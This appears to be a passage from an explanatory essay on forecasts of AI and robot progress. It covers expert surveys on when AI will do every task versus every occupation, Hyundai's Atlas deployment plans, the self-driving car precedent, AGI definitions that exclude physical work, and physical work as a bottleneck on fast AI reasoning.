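The machine learning experts surveyed may have made the mistake Minsky described and assumed folding was simple because people do it without effort. Also, 82 percent of them worked in universities, and probably few handled robots every day. But in a similar survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, roboticists were not much more cautious about AI in general. Their median date for machines that outdo people at everything was 2065, compared with 2061 for other AI experts.

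### Later rounds of the survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when other researchers repeated the exercise in 2019, their respondents were more optimistic about LEGO than those of 2016. The added optimism made the forecasts less accurate.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of a much larger group, 2,778 researchers, about when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave at least even odds that laundry would become feasible within ten years. They expected it to take 17 years for robots to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and 22 years for AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of top journals. The task they expected to take longest, at 27 years, was solving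 a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

That problem took less than three years. In July 2026, OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture settled a question about 50 years old, although the survey also required that the AI have no human help, which is harder to establish. AI has yet to wire a house. Researchers who had already used ChatGPT expected the hardest mathematics to come after electrical work, and their forecast for the mathematics was more than two decades too late.

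They showed the same tendency when asked to name an occupation that machines would take over last. They named jobs in computing and mathematics most often (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). Building trades were not in the top five. Goldberg expects the reverse, and told The Robot Report that the trades "are very safe".

The surveys also asked when unaided machines would do everything better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents got a question about "every task" and others one about all occupations:

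| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts, the organisation behind the series, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About one in ten of the researchers it contacted replied, and it thinks staff of the leading AI companies are underrepresented.

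An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. One suggestion they make is that people think of physical handling when they imagine automating an occupation but not when they imagine automating a task. If that is right, part of the gap reflects how far respondents expect machines' manual skills to lag behind their reasoning. But the questions also differ in other ways. For example, people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one before giving their answer, which may have made them more cautious.

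Small differences in wording had a large effect on forecasts throughout the surveys. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put even odds on AI being able to do every task after 17 years, while the forecast from those who gave probabilities for fixed years was 34. No date in these surveys should be taken as precise, but wording doesn't explain the order of the 2016 milestones, because all of them used the same mix of questions.

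### Timetables for robots

Hyundai has published the most specific plan, announcing in January 2026 that Atlas would start putting parts in order at its Georgia plant in 2028. Boston Dynamics wants the robot to assemble parts by 2030 and later to do repetitive movements and heavy lifting, according to Sports Chosun. The training centre in Georgia is to grow to about ten times its present size in 2027. Hyundai plans to put 25,000 Atlas robots in its own and Kia's factories over the next several years, and to build an American plant that can make 30,000 robots a year.

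These plans go far beyond what Boston Dynamics has done so far. By the start of 2026, it had placed about 2,000 robots of other kinds with customers. The new plant could build all 25,000 in ten months at full capacity, so production probably won't be the main constraint. The robots also have to be worth installing, and in autumn 2026 Atlas was still learning the job planned for 2028. Assembly is much harder than sequencing, because each part has to fit and a small error can jam it.

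Other predictions concern much broader abilities, which explains some of the disagreement:

| Who | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Atlas assembles car parts in prepared factories | By 2030 |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Robots outdo human surgeons | Within five years of 2025 |
| Goldberg | Humanoids work as surgeons or household butlers | Not within ten years of 2025 |
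| Brooks | Humanoids do people's manual work equally well and for less money | Not within decades |

Boston Dynamics could meet its target without proving either sceptic wrong, because the target covers only prepared factories. Musk and Goldberg contradict each other directly. Brooks calls the belief that humanoids will soon replace manual workers "pure fantasy thinking", and reports that investors had asked why his company still builds robots on wheels when humanoids would take most human jobs within two years. He said this in September 2025, so the shortest of the forecasts he ridicules can be checked in 2027. He expects plenty of robots to be called humanoids in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's machines.

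Brooks also has a rule of thumb, which Understanding AI quotes, that a new technology rarely gets into a working robot within ten years of its first laboratory demonstration. As with legs, whether towel folding fits the rule depends on where the count starts. It fits if the count starts with the Berkeley robot of 2010, about fifteen years before Dyna's commercial robots, but fits badly if it starts with the trained policies that Dyna's robots use, which are only a few years old.

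Self-driving cars are the obvious precedent. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said in 2015 that his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would never need a driving licence. A year later Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs driverless taxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a car that drives itself everywhere. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote that learning for robot hands feels the way self-driving cars did in 2015. If the comparison holds, working products will arrive about a decade after the excitement, first in prepared places. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a robot that drops a towel does far less harm than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, so robots can go on sale while still making more mistakes.

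### Forecasts of AGI that leave out hands

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) don't always cover physical skills, though headlines about AGI are easy to misread as forecasts about robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which AGI means a system that outdoes highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could qualify without being able to change a light bulb. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, at 2047.

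In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists, under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). By contrast, the "every task" question in the AI Impacts surveys includes plumbing and surgery. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question of each kind. Its weaker version of AGI needs only a computer, while the stronger one must also assemble a detailed model car from instructions. Forecasters there have put the stronger version several years later, though it also includes harder written tests.

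A forecast can also include physical work without anyone noticing. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel to choose among scenarios for 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* points out that even the slowest scenario has AI doing fairly standard tasks in homes and factories. A respondent who expects great advances in software but clumsy robots therefore has no scenario that matches their view.

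### If reasoning runs ahead of hands

Judging by the order of events so far, AI will probably do most desk work long before it can do most manual work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI systems carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. No comparable trend exists for robots, and the most impressive tasks they can do would still take a person several minutes at most.

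Physical work would then limit what fast reasoning can achieve. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. If a fraction p of a project's time goes into physical work that AI can't speed up, the project can go at most 1/p times faster. A drug trial or a new power station in which a third of the time is physical work would go only three times faster, even if AI did everything else instantly.

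The usual reply is that p would not stay fixed, because capable AI would also help develop robots. It could write better simulators, design rewards and search recordings for the cause of each failure. ANYmal's engineers spent days adjusting its rewards by hand, and an AI system could try many versions overnight. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought also argued in 2025 that AI would not have to wait for robot hands, because it could direct human workers step by step and make each of them more productive.

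This reply is strongest for software and weaker for hardware and safety. People teleoperating the same arm worked seven times faster than the best policy, so the policy was the main obstacle there. Where that is true, better AI research should help a great deal. For hardware, Understanding AI describes a fault at Agility Robotics in which one leg of a few robots failed whenever they crouched and worked again when they stood up. A circuit board had flexed slightly over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. Engineers found this only because the robots had been at work for a while.

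A thousand robots can together gather a year's worth of practice in about nine hours, but this doesn't show whether a robot's finger will last a year. Engineers can shorten durability tests by running a part day and night under heavier loads. This works for the kinds of wear they already know to look for, but Agility's engineers, for example, had not been looking for a bending circuit board.
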